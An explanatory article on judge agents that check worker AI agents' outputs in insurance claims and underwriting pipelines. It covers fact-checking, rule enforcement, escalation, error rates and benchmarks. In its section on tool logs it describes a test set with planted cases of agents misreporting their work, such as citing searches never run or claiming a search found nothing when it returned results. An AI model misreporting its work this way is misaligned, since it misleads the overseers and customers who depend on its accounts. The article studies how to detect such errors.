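# Judge agents in multi-agent insurance systems: checking facts, enforcing policy rules and escalating cases to people

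## What is a judge agent in an insurance pipeline?

A judge agent is an AI program that checks the output of another AI program, called a worker agent, before anyone relies on it. In insurance, that output might be a finding that a policy covers a flooded kitchen, or a draft decision to insure a restaurant. The judge compares the output with the documents and the rules, then passes it on, returns it for correction, or hands the case to a person (escalation). Engineers also call the judge a critic, a verifier, a reviewer or an audit agent, but readers can't infer much about the design from the name.

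The European Union's insurance authority, EIOPA (2026), surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries and found that nearly two-thirds were using generative AI (models that produce text and other content), though most had not got past a proof of concept. The risk they cited most often was hallucination, where a model makes a statement that its sources do not support. A judge agent is one way to catch such statements before they lead to a payment or a refusal.

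### The insurance work and the programs that do it

Underwriting is the decision whether to insure an applicant, on what terms and at what price. The underwriter reads the application, looks up outside records about the applicant, and compares both with the company rules, which are the insurer's own guidelines and limits. *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (Richardson, Meyers and colleagues, 2026) describes the outcome as accepting the application, rejecting it or referring it to a person ("referral" is the underwriters' word for escalation). Much of the work is clerical. *Governing the Edge* (Singh and Bhowmick, 2026) divides a typical 40-minute commercial submission into 10 minutes of reading, 15 of looking things up, 10 of checking compliance rules and 5 of writing up the record. The split must be rough, because it leaves no time for the risk decision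 itself.

Claims handling starts after a loss. The insurer establishes what happened, whether the policy was in force, whether the policy wording (the text of the contract) covers the loss, and how much it owes. It also looks for signs of fraud before paying or declining the claim.

In an invented example, a homeowner reports a burst pipe and submits a repair invoice for $8,400. The policy has a $500 deductible, the part of a loss the policyholder bears. It covers water that escapes suddenly but excludes gradual leakage, such as a slow drip that rots the floor over months. If the pipe burst and everything on the invoice is covered repair work, the insurer owes $7,900. If the pipe had been leaking since last winter, the insurer probably owes nothing. The subtraction is trivial, but whether the leak was sudden is a question of fact that the documents may not settle.

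Straight-through processing means deciding a case like this from start to finish without a person, and the automation rate is the share of cases that an insurer decides that way. PropertyCasualty360's *Using AI and automation to transform claims handling* (2018) traces the idea to financial services in the 1990s, and cites an insurance claim that the start-up insurer Lemonade processed in three seconds in 2017. Earlier automation used fixed if-then rules, which are fast and repeatable, as Richardson and colleagues note, but fail on cases that their programmers did not foresee. Much of what an insurer needs to know is also in free text, such as a plumber's report, an adjuster's notes or a shopkeeper's description of the business.

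Language models can work with that text, for example by summarising a report or drafting a coverage opinion. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of writing to predict how a passage continues. What it learned is stored in numerical weights, and it has no access to the policy in question unless it is given it. It can also write a fluent sentence about a sprinkler system that nobody installed.

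An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools, such as a document search, a calculator or a database connection. Richardson and colleagues divide the loop into four steps. The agent interprets the goal, plans sub-tasks and calls tools for them, checks the intermediate results and adjusts, and stops when it has met the goal or its uncertainty reaches a set threshold. They say that "agentic" in their system means an organised set of defined steps and does not imply independent authority.

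A multi-agent pipeline divides one case among several agents. The pipeline that Richardson and colleagues built for small-business policies has three agents. One sorts applications into those that fit what the insurer wants to cover, those that do not, and those that are unclear. Another works out why a case is unclear and searches the underwriting guidebook or outside data for the missing information. The third checks conclusions that depend on combining several facts, then sends its reasoning back to the sorting agent for a final evaluation. Anthropic's guide *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* lists the arrangements the company sees most often, which are agents in sequence, agents in parallel, and an "evaluator-optimizer" pattern, where the evaluator acts as a judge of outputs that need repeated refinement.

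A drawback of dividing the work is that each agent inherits the mistakes of those before it. If three worker agents in a row each handle 98 claims in 100 correctly, and their errors are independent, only about 94 claims in 100 come through all three without an error. In the burst-pipe claim, if one agent misreads the invoice as $4,800, the payment agent correctly subtracts $500 but proposes the wrong payment, $4,300.

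### From scoring chatbots to checking live cases

The idea of using a model as a judge comes from research on chatbots. Open questions have no single correct answer for a program to match, so *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) used strong large language models (LLMs) to compare or grade the answers. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

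Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-as-a-Judge*, used an agent as the judge, which could assess the steps of the work as well as its result. They tested it on 55 software-development tasks with a total of 365 requirements. The agent's verdicts matched the consensus of three human experts about 90% of the time, compared with 70% for a plain model judge. The human standard was itself inconsistent, since pairs of those experts disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of their judgments before they conferred.

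The two kinds of judge differ in where their evidence comes from. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines the simpler kind as a function, *ŷ = J(x, C)*, where *x* is the work under evaluation, *C* is the material supplied with it (instructions, reference answers, documents), and *ŷ* is the verdict. This judge receives nothing else. An agentic judge starts with the same material but runs a series of checks, adding each result to what it has before the next check, until it reaches a verdict. Under the survey's definition, at least one of an agentic judge's checks must obtain evidence, verify a particular point, or reconsider a judgment in light of another check's findings. A fixed checklist can qualify as long as its results feed into the verdict, but calling a model "the auditor" or asking it the same question five times and taking a vote is not enough.

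Insurers can use either kind of judge, but the difference matters when a fact is missing from the claim file. In the burst-pipe claim, the insurer's policy system records whether the homeowner's policy was in force on the day of the loss. If nobody put that record in the file, a judge with access to the system can look it up, but a judge confined to the file cannot check it, however capable its model.

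Both early studies used their judges to score AI systems in tests, and many companies still use models this way. An engineering article from Anthropic describes how Descript, which makes video-editing software, moved from grading its agent's work by hand to using model graders. Its product team sets the criteria, and people periodically calibrate the graders. Engineers read the scores from this kind of grader and may change the system, but no customer is waiting on the result.

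A judge agent acts on live cases. Its verdict determines what happens next to a homeowner's claim, and a mistaken pass can send out the wrong sum the same day. It also has no expert decisions to compare against, whereas a test designer can collect them in advance. The same model with the same instructions could both grade test cases and judge live claims, but a good score on the tests is only indirect evidence of how well it will judge live claims, because live files may be messier and may contain different errors.

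### Where the judge sits

A judge can sit between two steps of the pipeline to stop a bad intermediate result from going further. Singh and Bhowmick place a compliance check between the agents that assess risk and those that analyse coverage and set a price. If the check returns PASS, the case moves on. If it returns FAIL, the case goes to a person. If it returns CONFLICT, the check runs once more with a fuller prompt, and the case goes to a person unless the second result is PASS. This judge is a hybrid in which ordinary program code enforces the strictest rules and a language model handles only the softer warnings. In their worked example, a courier firm with three vans applies for cover, and its principal driver has three major violations in three years. The check fails and pricing never runs. A comparison pipeline with its compliance check at the end caught the same problem after pricing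 the submission, so for this applicant the earlier check only avoided unnecessary work.

Checking at every step takes time and adds computing costs, and a judge in the middle of the pipeline can review only what has been produced so far. It might approve a coverage finding on the burst pipe before any agent has opened the invoice, where the plumber may have described the pipe's condition.

The judge can instead check a case just before an action that is hard to reverse, such as making a payment, sending a refusal letter or issuing a policy, when the file is as complete as it will get. Singh and Bhowmick also have a gate here. After coverage analysis and pricing, a case with a confidence score below 0.80, on a scale from 0 to 1, goes to a person instead of on to a final decision. In straight-through processing, this is the last check. It makes sense to check refusals as well as payments, because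 a homeowner whom the insurer wrongly turns down may accept the letter, and then nobody finds the error.

The remaining position for a judge is at the end of the automated work, just before a person makes the decision. In *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique*, Roy and Singh (2026) tested a critic that challenges a draft recommendation before a human underwriter sees it. The audit agent in Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* summarises the other agents' decisions for the person who decides on payment. That person may still catch an error the judge missed, but this depends on how closely they look, and a tidy summary with an approval on it may not encourage them to check carefully.

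An insurer need not choose a single position. One check after document reading and another before payment would cover quite different mistakes.

### What it can decide, and what it reads

A judge agent rules on the worker agent's output, not on the claim itself. If a worker proposes to refuse the burst-pipe claim because of months of leakage, and the file does show that leakage, the judge should pass the refusal. If the worker proposes to pay $8,400 without subtracting the deductible, the judge should return the work, even though the homeowner is entitled to most of the money.

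Designs differ in which verdicts the judge can give. Roy and Singh's critic lists its objections, tags each with a severity, and ends with either "Approved" or "Requires_Revision". The worker gets one round of revision, and a person then decides every case, so the critic has little need for a separate escalation verdict. The verifier in *A Multi-Agent Approach for Claim Verification from Tabular Data Documents* (2026) also either approves the work or asks for a revision. ("Claim" in that title means a factual statement, not an insurance claim.) The answers it reviews carry one of three labels: support, refute, or not enough information.

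Insurance needs something like that third label. Suppose no document in the burst-pipe file shows how long the water had been escaping. Then neither "sudden" nor "gradual" has support, and returning the work helps only if the worker can get new evidence, such as a plumber's report. Otherwise the case should go to a person, who can call the homeowner and ask. A worker that must answer yes or no will tend to pick one, and a judge that can only approve or return the work has no good way to prevent that. Returns also need a limit, or the two agents could trade revisions indefinitely. Both underwriting systems described here allow one automatic retry or revision.

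The errors a judge can catch depend on what it reads. At a minimum, it receives the worker's conclusion and explanation and can check whether the conclusion follows from the explanation, which is much of what the verifier for tabular documents does. That check would miss the misread invoice, because "The invoice is for $4,800, the deductible is $500, pay $4,300" is coherent. The judge needs the invoice itself to find the mistake. Roy and Singh's critic therefore reads the draft and the reasoning behind it, and also checks every stated fact against the submission and the insurer's guidelines. Singh and Bhowmick's system applies strict compliance rules to fields that another agent has extracted from the application. It always applies the rules correctly, but Singh and Bhowmick acknowledge that the result will be wrong if the extraction was wrong.

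For the burst pipe, a well-supplied judge would have the draft decision, the worker's reasons, the invoice and any reports, the policy wording with its exclusions, the relevant company rules, and the policy record showing dates and deductible. Even the worker's reasons may need careful handling, because a judge can follow a wrong answer that it would not have reached alone. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, when grading elementary mathematics, could accept a wrong solution to a problem it was able to solve when asked separately. In a small trial it accepted wrong answers 14 times out of 20. Prompting it to reason step by step reduced that to 6, and supplying a reference solution reduced it to 3. Today's models are far better at mathematics, so those counts are out of date. Supplying a reference still makes sense for insurance, where the nearest equivalent is the source document, or a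 calculation that the judge makes before it looks at the worker's.

### Counting a judge's hits and misses

Three rates describe how well a judge works. For example, in a hypothetical batch, worker agents process 10,000 claims and get 400 wrong. A judge reviews every claim and either passes it or flags it. Flagging a claim means returning the work or escalating it.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
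|---|---|---|---|
| Worker's output is wrong | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| Worker's output is correct | 480 | 9,120 | 9,600 |
| Total | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |

The catch rate is the share of real errors that the judge flags (320 of 400, or 80%). Researchers also call it recall or sensitivity. The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the judge flags (480 of 9,600, or 5%). Precision is the share of flags that point to real errors (320 of 800, or 40%).

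People often find the last number surprising. A judge with a false alarm rate of only 5% is wrong in most of its flags, because correct claims outnumber faulty ones by 24 to 1 and a small slice of a large group outweighs a large slice of a small one. If *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

precision = *ec* / (*ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*).

Precision therefore depends on the workers as well as on the judge. If the workers improve until only 100 claims in 10,000 are wrong, and the judge doesn't change, only 80 of its 575 flags will be real errors, a precision of 14%. Someone who reviewed only the flags might conclude that the judge had gotten worse.

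The judge's flags are useful even though only 40% of them are correct. The 800 flagged claims contain 320 errors, while 800 claims chosen at random would contain about 32. The error rate is just under 0.9% among the claims the judge passes, compared with 4% among all claims.

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is a poor measure here. This judge is right on 9,440 of 10,000 claims (94.4%), but a judge that passed every claim without reading it would be right on 96%.

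Authors also use different names for these rates, which makes published figures easy to misread. Roy and Singh report a "false positive rate" of 12% for their critic, and explain that about one flag in eight was a non-issue. This is a share of the flags, so precision is 88%, but the figure can't be used to work out how many correct outputs the critic flagged. In the batch of 10,000, 60% of the flags are false, while the false alarm rate is 5%.

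If the insurer sends every flag to a person and decides the rest automatically, it automates 92% of decisions. These include the 80 errors that the judge missed, about one in every 115 claims, and the judge's output doesn't distinguish them from the other 9,120.

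## How does a judge agent check facts?

A judge agent can read a whole draft decision and give one verdict on it. This takes little compute, but it works badly on drafts that are almost right. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, tested several checkers on summaries of news articles, 57 of which contained something the article did not support. A commercial model that judged each summary as a whole caught 21. Hobbs and Hinson's own system, which breaks a summary into parts and asks more than one model about each part, caught 33. They sell the system, and 57 is a small sample, but the result is plausible because one wrong name or date is easy to miss in an otherwise correct paragraph.

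Alternatively, the judge can split the draft into single statements and check each one. It looks for the passage or record that bears on the statement and labels the statement as supported, contradicted or not found. It then combines the labels into a verdict.

### Working through the burst-pipe claim

Suppose the worker agent drafts this: "The policy was in force on January 14, when the pipe burst and water escaped suddenly. The plumber's invoice is for $4,800 and the deductible is $500, so the insurer owes $4,300." These two sentences contain six statements.

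| Statement | What the judge finds | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The policy was in force on January 14 | Policy record: cover runs from June 1 to May 31 | Supported |
| The loss happened on January 14 | Claim form: January 14 | Supported |
| The water escaped suddenly | Claim form: "burst pipe"; invoice: nothing on how the pipe failed | Not found |
| The invoice is for $4,800 | Invoice total: $8,400 | Contradicted |
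| The deductible is $500 | Policy record: $500 | Supported |
| The amount after the deductible is $4,300 | $8,400 − $500 = $7,900 | Contradicted |

A language model usually does the splitting. *HalluHard* (2026), a test of hallucination in long conversations, uses one to extract "atomic" claims, which are small enough to check separately. The splitter has to keep enough context for each statement to make sense alone ("it was in force" is useless without the policy and the date) and record who reported what. The claim form proves that the homeowner reported a burst pipe, but not that the pipe burst. The table is for an insurer that accepts the homeowner's word for the date but wants independent evidence of the cause.

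The judge next finds the evidence. *InFi-Check* (2026) links every sentence under review to the source sentences that support it, so that a reviewer can look them up. A model can misquote its evidence, so the system in *PRIME* (2026) uses ordinary program code to accept a quotation only if the agent has opened the text and the quotation matches it word for word. In tests on clinical-trial registrations and security advisories, the code rejected 72 of the agent's 370 quotations, all because the wording did not match. Some may have been fair paraphrases. Word-for-word matching is still a useful safeguard that takes little computation, but it shows only that a passage exists. The judge must still work out whether the passage supports the statement.

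Some evidence isn't text. A burst-pipe file probably includes photographs of the floor. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026) tested a document-reading method on medical records and left property claims with photographs and contractors' estimates to future research.

Finally, the judge combines the labels. The simplest rule is to pass a draft only if the evidence supports every statement. Under that rule the judge returns this draft with two objections. The worker can fix the invoice figure by rereading the invoice, but the missing evidence about the leak has to come from outside the file.

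This strict rule causes more trouble in longer drafts because small error rates add up. *InsClaimBench* (2026) tested six models on synthetic insurance claims, with an average of about 23 true-or-false questions per claim. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, answered 95.5% of the questions correctly but got every question right in only 36.9% of claims. Independent errors would produce a similar figure, about 35% (0.955^23).

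Not every error changes the outcome. The same model separately decided whether each claim was payable, and it was right in about three-quarters of the claims where it had answered at least one detailed question wrongly. A judge that returned a draft for any error would therefore return many sound decisions. It needs to identify which statements the decision depends on. For example, it should hold up the burst-pipe payment over a wrong deductible, but not over a wrong phone number for the plumber.

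The verdict should also list any questions the judge could not resolve. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), which checks the finished work of software agents, gives a verdict that lists the completed checks, the evidence for them and any unresolved items, so that someone else can inspect or challenge it. For the burst pipe claim, "return: invoice misread, cause of leak not established" is much more useful than a score of 0.6.

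### Why "not found" must differ from "false"

If the judge marks "the water escaped suddenly" as false, the next agent may conclude that the water leaked gradually, which the policy excludes. The insurer then refuses the homeowner's claim because the plumber wrote a short invoice. If the judge marks the statement as true, the insurer pays without establishing the cause.

Many fact-checking tests merge "refute" and "not enough information" into one label. *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* describes LLM-AggreFact, a widely used benchmark in which each item consists of a document, a statement and a yes-or-no answer on whether the document supports the statement. A checker can get a perfect score on such a test without being able to tell a statement the document contradicts from one it neither supports nor contradicts. An insurer that needs this distinction has to test for it separately.

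A judge may report "not found" because it searched for the wrong word, because the scanned page failed to open, or because the invoice does not mention the cause. When the judge in *HalluHard* does not have enough evidence, it rewrites its query and searches again. It then flags statements it still cannot settle for separate handling, and uses another flag for technical failures. An insurer's judge would need something similar, because an unreadable invoice may well contain the answer.

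Models don't always give the "not enough information" answer when they should. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, tested this by removing evidence. A model judged a statement and cited the sentences it relied on. The researchers deleted those sentences and asked again, for up to four rounds. If *a*₀ is the model's accuracy with the full text and *a*₁ is the share of statements on which it still gives the original correct label after the first deletion, their measure of sensitivity is

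sensitivity = 1 − *a*₁/*a*₀.

A model that relied entirely on the deleted sentences would switch to "not enough information" every time and score 1. On statements checked against Wikipedia, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.55, so it kept 45% of its original accuracy without the evidence it had cited. Some of that remaining accuracy is legitimate, because an article may give the same fact twice. But after four rounds of deletions, GPT-4o-mini still kept 22%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite kept under 2%. Both are small models, and newer models perform better.

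Deng and colleagues trained one checker in the usual way, on statements paired with their evidence. They trained another on the same kind of pairs plus copies with the evidence removed, which were labelled "not enough information". Both were about 96% accurate on the ordinary test. After the first deletion of evidence, the conventionally trained checker kept 89% of its accuracy and the other kept 1%. An accuracy score therefore does not measure whether a checker depends on the evidence.

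The problem is smaller in insurance because no model can have memorised this homeowner's invoice. But a model may still fill a gap in the file using training data about typical deductibles and what insurers usually sell. An insurer can run a version of the same test by removing the invoice from the file and checking whether the judge still labels "$8,400" as supported.

### Finding contradictions between documents

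A judge that stops at the first passage supporting a statement will miss any conflict between that passage and another document. Suppose a worker agent states that the loss occurred on January 14. The claim form gives that date, but the invoice shows that the plumber first came on January 9. A judge that reads only the form will approve the statement.

A judge agent can look for conflicts between documents by searching for evidence against each statement as well as for it. It can also list the facts that matter, such as the date, address, cause and amount, and record the value each document gives, with the page. Code can then compare dates and sums, while a language model compares descriptions like "burst" and "long-standing drip". Making this list also takes less work than reading the documents in pairs, since ten documents make 45 pairs.

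Two documents can give different figures without contradicting each other. A plumber might estimate $7,600 before opening the wall and charge $8,400 afterwards, and both documents would be accurate. Hobbs and Hinson's system had a rule that compared the numbers in a statement with those in its source. On their full test, the rule rejected 136 statements, 107 of which were supported. A rule that accounted for what each number refers to would presumably do better.

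The system also counts a contradiction only if two models agree on it. On a sample of 2,992 statements, it kept 2.7 percentage points more of the supported statements than the strictest of its three models did alone, but caught 2.0 points fewer of the unsupported ones. This trade-off seems reasonable for a minor detail but less so for the date of loss on a large payment.

When the judge finds a conflict, it usually can't tell which document is right. The homeowner or the plumber may have typed the wrong date, or the pipe may have been leaking for days. The judge should report both dates with their sources, without choosing between them. It is unclear how often judges do this on real claims. The files in *InsClaimBench* are synthetic, and the paper acknowledges that real ones may contain missing, inconsistent or conflicting evidence.

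### The file, outside records and the worker's own account

These checks all use the claim file as the standard, so they catch misreadings like the $4,800 but not false documents. If the homeowner altered the invoice, the judge will still correctly find that the file supports $8,400.

Outside records can expose some false documents. Weather data show whether it was below freezing on January 14. A property register can confirm who owns the house, and a company register can confirm that a business applicant exists. But the nearest weather station may be miles away, and a freezing night makes a burst more likely without proving that one happened.

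The judge also has to consult the right edition of a record. Dsouza, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026) included this problem in UNDERWRITE, a test for underwriting agents described in *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments*. To decide whether an applicant was officially a small business, an agent needed the applicant's code from the 2012 edition of an industry classification. It had direct access only to the 2022 codes and had to convert them using two other tables. An agent that skipped the conversion could get the wrong answer even though it used an official source.

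The judge can also compare the draft with a record of what the worker did. The worker's own explanation is weak evidence, because the same model wrote the draft. A log of its tool calls is better, because the software creates it independently of what the worker writes. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) provides a test set for checks of this kind, with 1,200 scenarios that contain a planted hallucination and 600 that don't. The planted errors include citing a search that the agent never ran, changing a value, miscounting results, and reporting that a search found nothing when it had returned results. The last error should concern insurers, because the only evidence for a statement such as "no earlier water claims at this address" may be a search in the log. The log shows whether the worker ran the search and what it returned, but not whether the worker searched for the right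 address.

A number can also be real but attached to the wrong thing. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) investigates this error in scientific papers written by AI agents. In the burst-pipe file, $500 might be both the deductible and the plumber's call-out fee, so finding "$500" in the file or the log doesn't confirm that a claim attaches it to the right item.

None of these comparisons will reveal what the worker left out, because they all start from statements in the draft. The *TidalWave Benchmark Technical Report* (2026) describes a new version of a mortgage underwriting agent that scored 89% on questions about loan applications but tended to omit transactions from its answers. The transactions it did list could all be correct. Likewise, a draft on the burst pipe might never mention an earlier claim for a slow leak under the same sink. To catch such omissions, the judge also has to go through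 the file for facts that matter and check that the draft deals with each one.

### How accurate are the checkers?

Researchers were checking text against its source before anyone built judge agents. Early checkers such as FactCC (2020) adapted models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. FActScore (2023) checked longer texts by splitting them into individual facts, and scored a generated biography by the share of its facts that Wikipedia supported. SAFE (2024) also split text into facts but looked for evidence with Google searches.

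Checking an answer sentence by sentence with GPT-4 could easily cost more than ten times as much as writing it, according to LLM-AggreFact. *MiniCheck* (Tang, 2024) showed that a small model trained on artificial examples could match GPT-4 at this task. Checking the whole LLM-AggreFact benchmark could cost $100 with GPT-4 and as little as $1 with smaller models. Those prices are old, but cost is still a reason to use small checkers.

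Other benchmarks test different parts of the problem. In *Factcheck-Bench*, Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues labelled the intermediate steps of a check as well as its final result, which helps to show where a checker went wrong. Google DeepMind (2024) released FACTS Grounding, which uses 1,719 examples to measure whether models keep to a supplied document when they write. Half of the examples are secret so that developers can't train on them. *InFi-Check* made nine faulty versions of each correct text, each by a different method, to teach a checker to name the type of error.

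Checkers are still needed even though the models that write text have improved. Hobbs and Hinson cite an October 2026 leaderboard from Vectara, a company that measures how often models add unsupported material when they summarise a document. The newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2%, all higher than the 5.6% rate for GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025.

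The best checkers now score about 79.5% on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of 29,320 statements from 11 datasets. GauntletScore reached 79.51% and the best single model, nimble-v4-max, reached 79.45%, a statistical tie. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported statements a checker accepts and the share of unsupported statements it rejects, so guessing would score 50%.

The average conceals large differences. Here are the results for GauntletScore and for one of the commercial models inside it, used alone with a single question per statement:

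| Material | GauntletScore: catch rate | GauntletScore: false alarm rate | Single model: catch rate | Single model: false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 datasets | 77.2% | 18.1% | 66.6% | 10.9% |
| Answers written from retrieved documents (RAGTruth) | 90.8% | 15.1% | 78.9% | 7.3% |
| Summaries of full news articles (AggreFact-CNN) | 57.9% | 5.0% | 36.8% | 2.6% |
| Answers to experts' questions (ExpertQA) | 59.5% | 39.5% | 51.3% | 29.9% |

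GauntletScore catches more errors than the single model but also raises more false alarms. On a dataset of statements from Wikipedia, it accepted 71% of the supported statements, while the single model accepted 88%. Its mistakes on this dataset came mostly from rejecting fair paraphrases or not confirming a statement because a trivial detail was missing, which is a known risk of checking text in very small pieces.

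Even the good result on retrieved documents means many unnecessary reviews. Only about 8% of those statements were unsupported, so the rates in the table imply that around two-thirds of GauntletScore's flags were false. False alarms also add up over a whole draft. With a false alarm rate of 18% per statement and independent errors, a correct draft with ten statements would have only a 14% chance of passing without a flag.

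Insurance statements about a deductible or an invoice total are probably easier to check than the average statement in this benchmark, and program code can check many of them. Statements about causes, however, may be more like the long news summaries, which combine a long source with a text that is mostly right. Hobbs and Hinson's system can search public records and rank sources by reliability, but they switched those functions off for the test and used only the documents supplied with the benchmark.

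A judge can use agreement between its checkers to decide when to skip a further check. For 20% of the statements, both of the faster models in GauntletScore were highly confident that the source supported the statement. The system did not consult its slower third model in these cases, and the two faster models were right 98.7% of the time.

### Invented products in UNDERWRITE

UNDERWRITE shows how hard it is to build a checker for one insurer's facts. Dsouza and colleagues at Snorkel AI, which makes data for training and testing AI, invented an insurer called All National Insurance, where an AI assistant helps an underwriter with applications from small businesses. GPT-4.1 plays the underwriter and reveals at most two pieces of information at a time, so the assistant has to ask good questions. The assistant also has written guidelines, a database with nine tables, and tools for searching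 them.

The assistant is given six types of task: classifying the business, deciding whether it counts as small, deciding whether the insurer wants this kind of risk, recommending other products, suggesting policy limits, and suggesting deductibles. Professional underwriters reviewed the tasks for realism, and only those they accepted are in the final set.

The researchers ran 13 models on 300 tasks, and the models got between 30% and about 90% of them right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 90.3% in the paper's table and 88.3% in its text, a difference of six tasks. GPT-5 and Grok 4 each scored 83.3%. Two models scored 30%, and one of them, GPT-OSS-120B, failed to complete 24% of its tasks, so its score partly reflects trouble with the test software. Even the leading models were inconsistent. Correctness for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell by roughly 20% when they had to get a task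 right in all four runs.

Models did worst where the insurer's rules were unusual. The researchers asked the two leading models to rate how surprising each correct answer was. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from close to 100% on the least surprising answers to 66% on the most surprising, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell only from 92% to 88%.

The most striking errors were recommendations of products that All National doesn't sell. The small models GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano made this error in 58% to 66% of product-recommendation tasks. These were all real products that other insurers commonly offer, such as cover for equipment breakdown. The errors also led the assistants to ask the underwriter irrelevant questions. The three most accurate models had low hallucination rates. Snorkel's first report on the benchmark, *Evaluating AI agents for insurance underwriting* (2025), found that OpenAI's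 best models at the time made this error in 15% to 45% of these tasks.

A judge that relies on general insurance knowledge would probably approve such a recommendation, since nothing about it looks odd. Dsouza and colleagues first tried to build a general hallucination detector with a language model. Most of their attempts had a high catch rate but low precision, because they also flagged other problems in the assistant's reasoning, such as faulty logic, as hallucinations.

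The researchers then built a much narrower detector. In its prompt, they listed the six types of insurance that All National sells and told the model to name every product in the answer, mark any that were not on the list, and ignore limits, deductibles and industry codes. This is statement-by-statement checking, but for only one kind of statement and with a closed list as the evidence. The detector was more than 95% accurate on 50 answers that an expert had labelled, but the researchers had refined the prompt on those same examples, so it may do somewhat worse on new ones. It also marked "commercial auto" as invented, although All National sells auto insurance, and they had to add a rule to correct this.

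The narrow detector is precise because it checks only one kind of fact, so it would miss an invented deductible. An insurer using this approach would need a separate check, with its own list or record, for each kind of fact, and would have to update the product check whenever it launched a product.

UNDERWRITE uses another model judge, GPT-4.1-mini, to compare each final answer with a reference answer. The judge agreed with a single human annotator on more than 95% of 100 conversations. For the later public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *SnorkelUnderwrite* reports 94.5% agreement between GPT-4.1 and human annotations on 200 conversations. Since the judges disagree with people on about 5% of conversations, a gap of two or three points between models is weak evidence that one is better.

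The leaderboard is now archived, with GPT-5.4 first at 91%, which left little room to measure further progress with this scoring method. Its successor, SnorkelUnderwrite 2.0, requires underwriting decisions that an auditor could trace, based on incomplete evidence scattered across several sources. The top model, Grok 4.7, scores 30.5%, and the next two are within half a percentage point of it.

Snorkel AI's *Enterprise environments and training AI agents for real-world workflows* describes an insurance simulation with more than 50 database tables, 100 documents and 47 tools. Snorkel now grades the decision, the state of the records afterwards, compliance with approval rules, and whether the agent gathered the evidence it needed. An agent that guesses the right answer without opening the driving record can therefore fail.

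## How does it check a decision against policy wording and company rules?

A worker agent can get every fact right and still propose a decision that breaks the rules, so the judge agent also checks the decision against the policy wording and the company rules. The policy wording binds both the insurer and the customer, and the insurer can't rewrite it after a loss, although it can change its company rules at any time.

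This check has three main designs. A language model can read the rules and judge the case. A program can apply rules that someone has turned into code. The two can also be combined, so that the model extracts the facts and the program applies the rules to them.

### One grocery shop, three designs

Richardson and colleagues use an invented shop to show how the designs differ. Maple Street Market leases 12,000 square feet, sells specialty groceries in the front half and uses the rest for offices and storage. The insurer accepts a specialty grocery only if the grocery portion is below 5,000 square feet. Here that portion is 6,000 square feet, so the insurer should reject the application, but that figure has to be calculated because it does not appear in the application.

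Suppose a worker agent has proposed to accept the shop. A model acting as judge has to find the rule in a 143-page guidebook and notice that the limit applies to the grocery portion, not the whole shop. Then it has to work out the grocery portion from a number and the word "half", and compare it with 5,000. Each step is easy for a current model, but it can skip one. In a single pass, GPT-5.2 got only about 70% of such multi-step cases right.

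A judge can also reach the correct verdict after skipping a step. A model that compared this shop's total area of 12,000 square feet, rather than its grocery area, with the 5,000 limit would still reject it. But if the shop had 8,000 square feet, a third of it grocery, the grocery area would be about 2,667 square feet, and the same shortcut would reject a shop that the insurer wants. It is therefore worth making the judge write down the figure it compared.

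In the second design, a programmer writes the rule as code:

`accept only if grocery_area < 5000`

The program applies this line the same way to every application, and an auditor can read it later. But if the form has a box for total area and none for grocery area, the program has nothing to compare, because it can't interpret "the front half".

The outcome then depends on how the programmer phrased the rule. If the program can't confirm the grocery area, "Accept only if the grocery area is below 5,000" stops the application, but "Reject if the grocery area is 5,000 or more" lets it through. An underwriter would think the two rules meant the same thing. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that turns written policies into code and prefers the first form for rules about confirmation and authorisation.

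The insurer could add a box for grocery area, which would solve the problem for this one rule. But the guidebook has 16 general requirements and six more for each of 127 types of business, or 778 in all. Many would need their own boxes, and applicants would leave a lot of those blank.

In the hybrid design, the model reads the application and returns a total area of 12,000 and a grocery share of 0.5, each with the sentence that supports it. The program multiplies the two values, gets 6,000 and rejects the shop. If the model can't find the floor area in the application or in outside records, it returns "not found" and the program refers the case to a person.

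As in Singh and Bhowmick's system, a wrong extraction leads to a wrong result. If the model returns a share of 0.3, the program calculates 3,600 and accepts the shop. A subtler problem is whether a storeroom full of tinned food counts as grocery space. Counting it makes no difference to the first shop, which is already over the limit, but it could make a difference to the shop with 8,000 square feet, where the other two-thirds might hold grocery stock. Somebody has to define "grocery portion", or the model will decide what it covers each time it fills in the value, without anyone seeing that decision.

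The hybrid still looks like the best default for company rules that contain numbers. Code alone is enough when the facts are already in a database, as deductibles usually are. A model has to judge rules that can't be reduced to a few values.

### How well do models follow written rules?

Much of the evidence comes from simulated customer service. In τ-bench and its successor τ²-bench, an agent talks to a simulated customer, follows a written policy and uses tools that change a database. The test compares the final database with the correct one. Sierra, which develops these tests and sells customer-service agents, reports in *𝜏-knowledge* that leading models routinely pass more than 80% of the airline, retail and telecom tasks.

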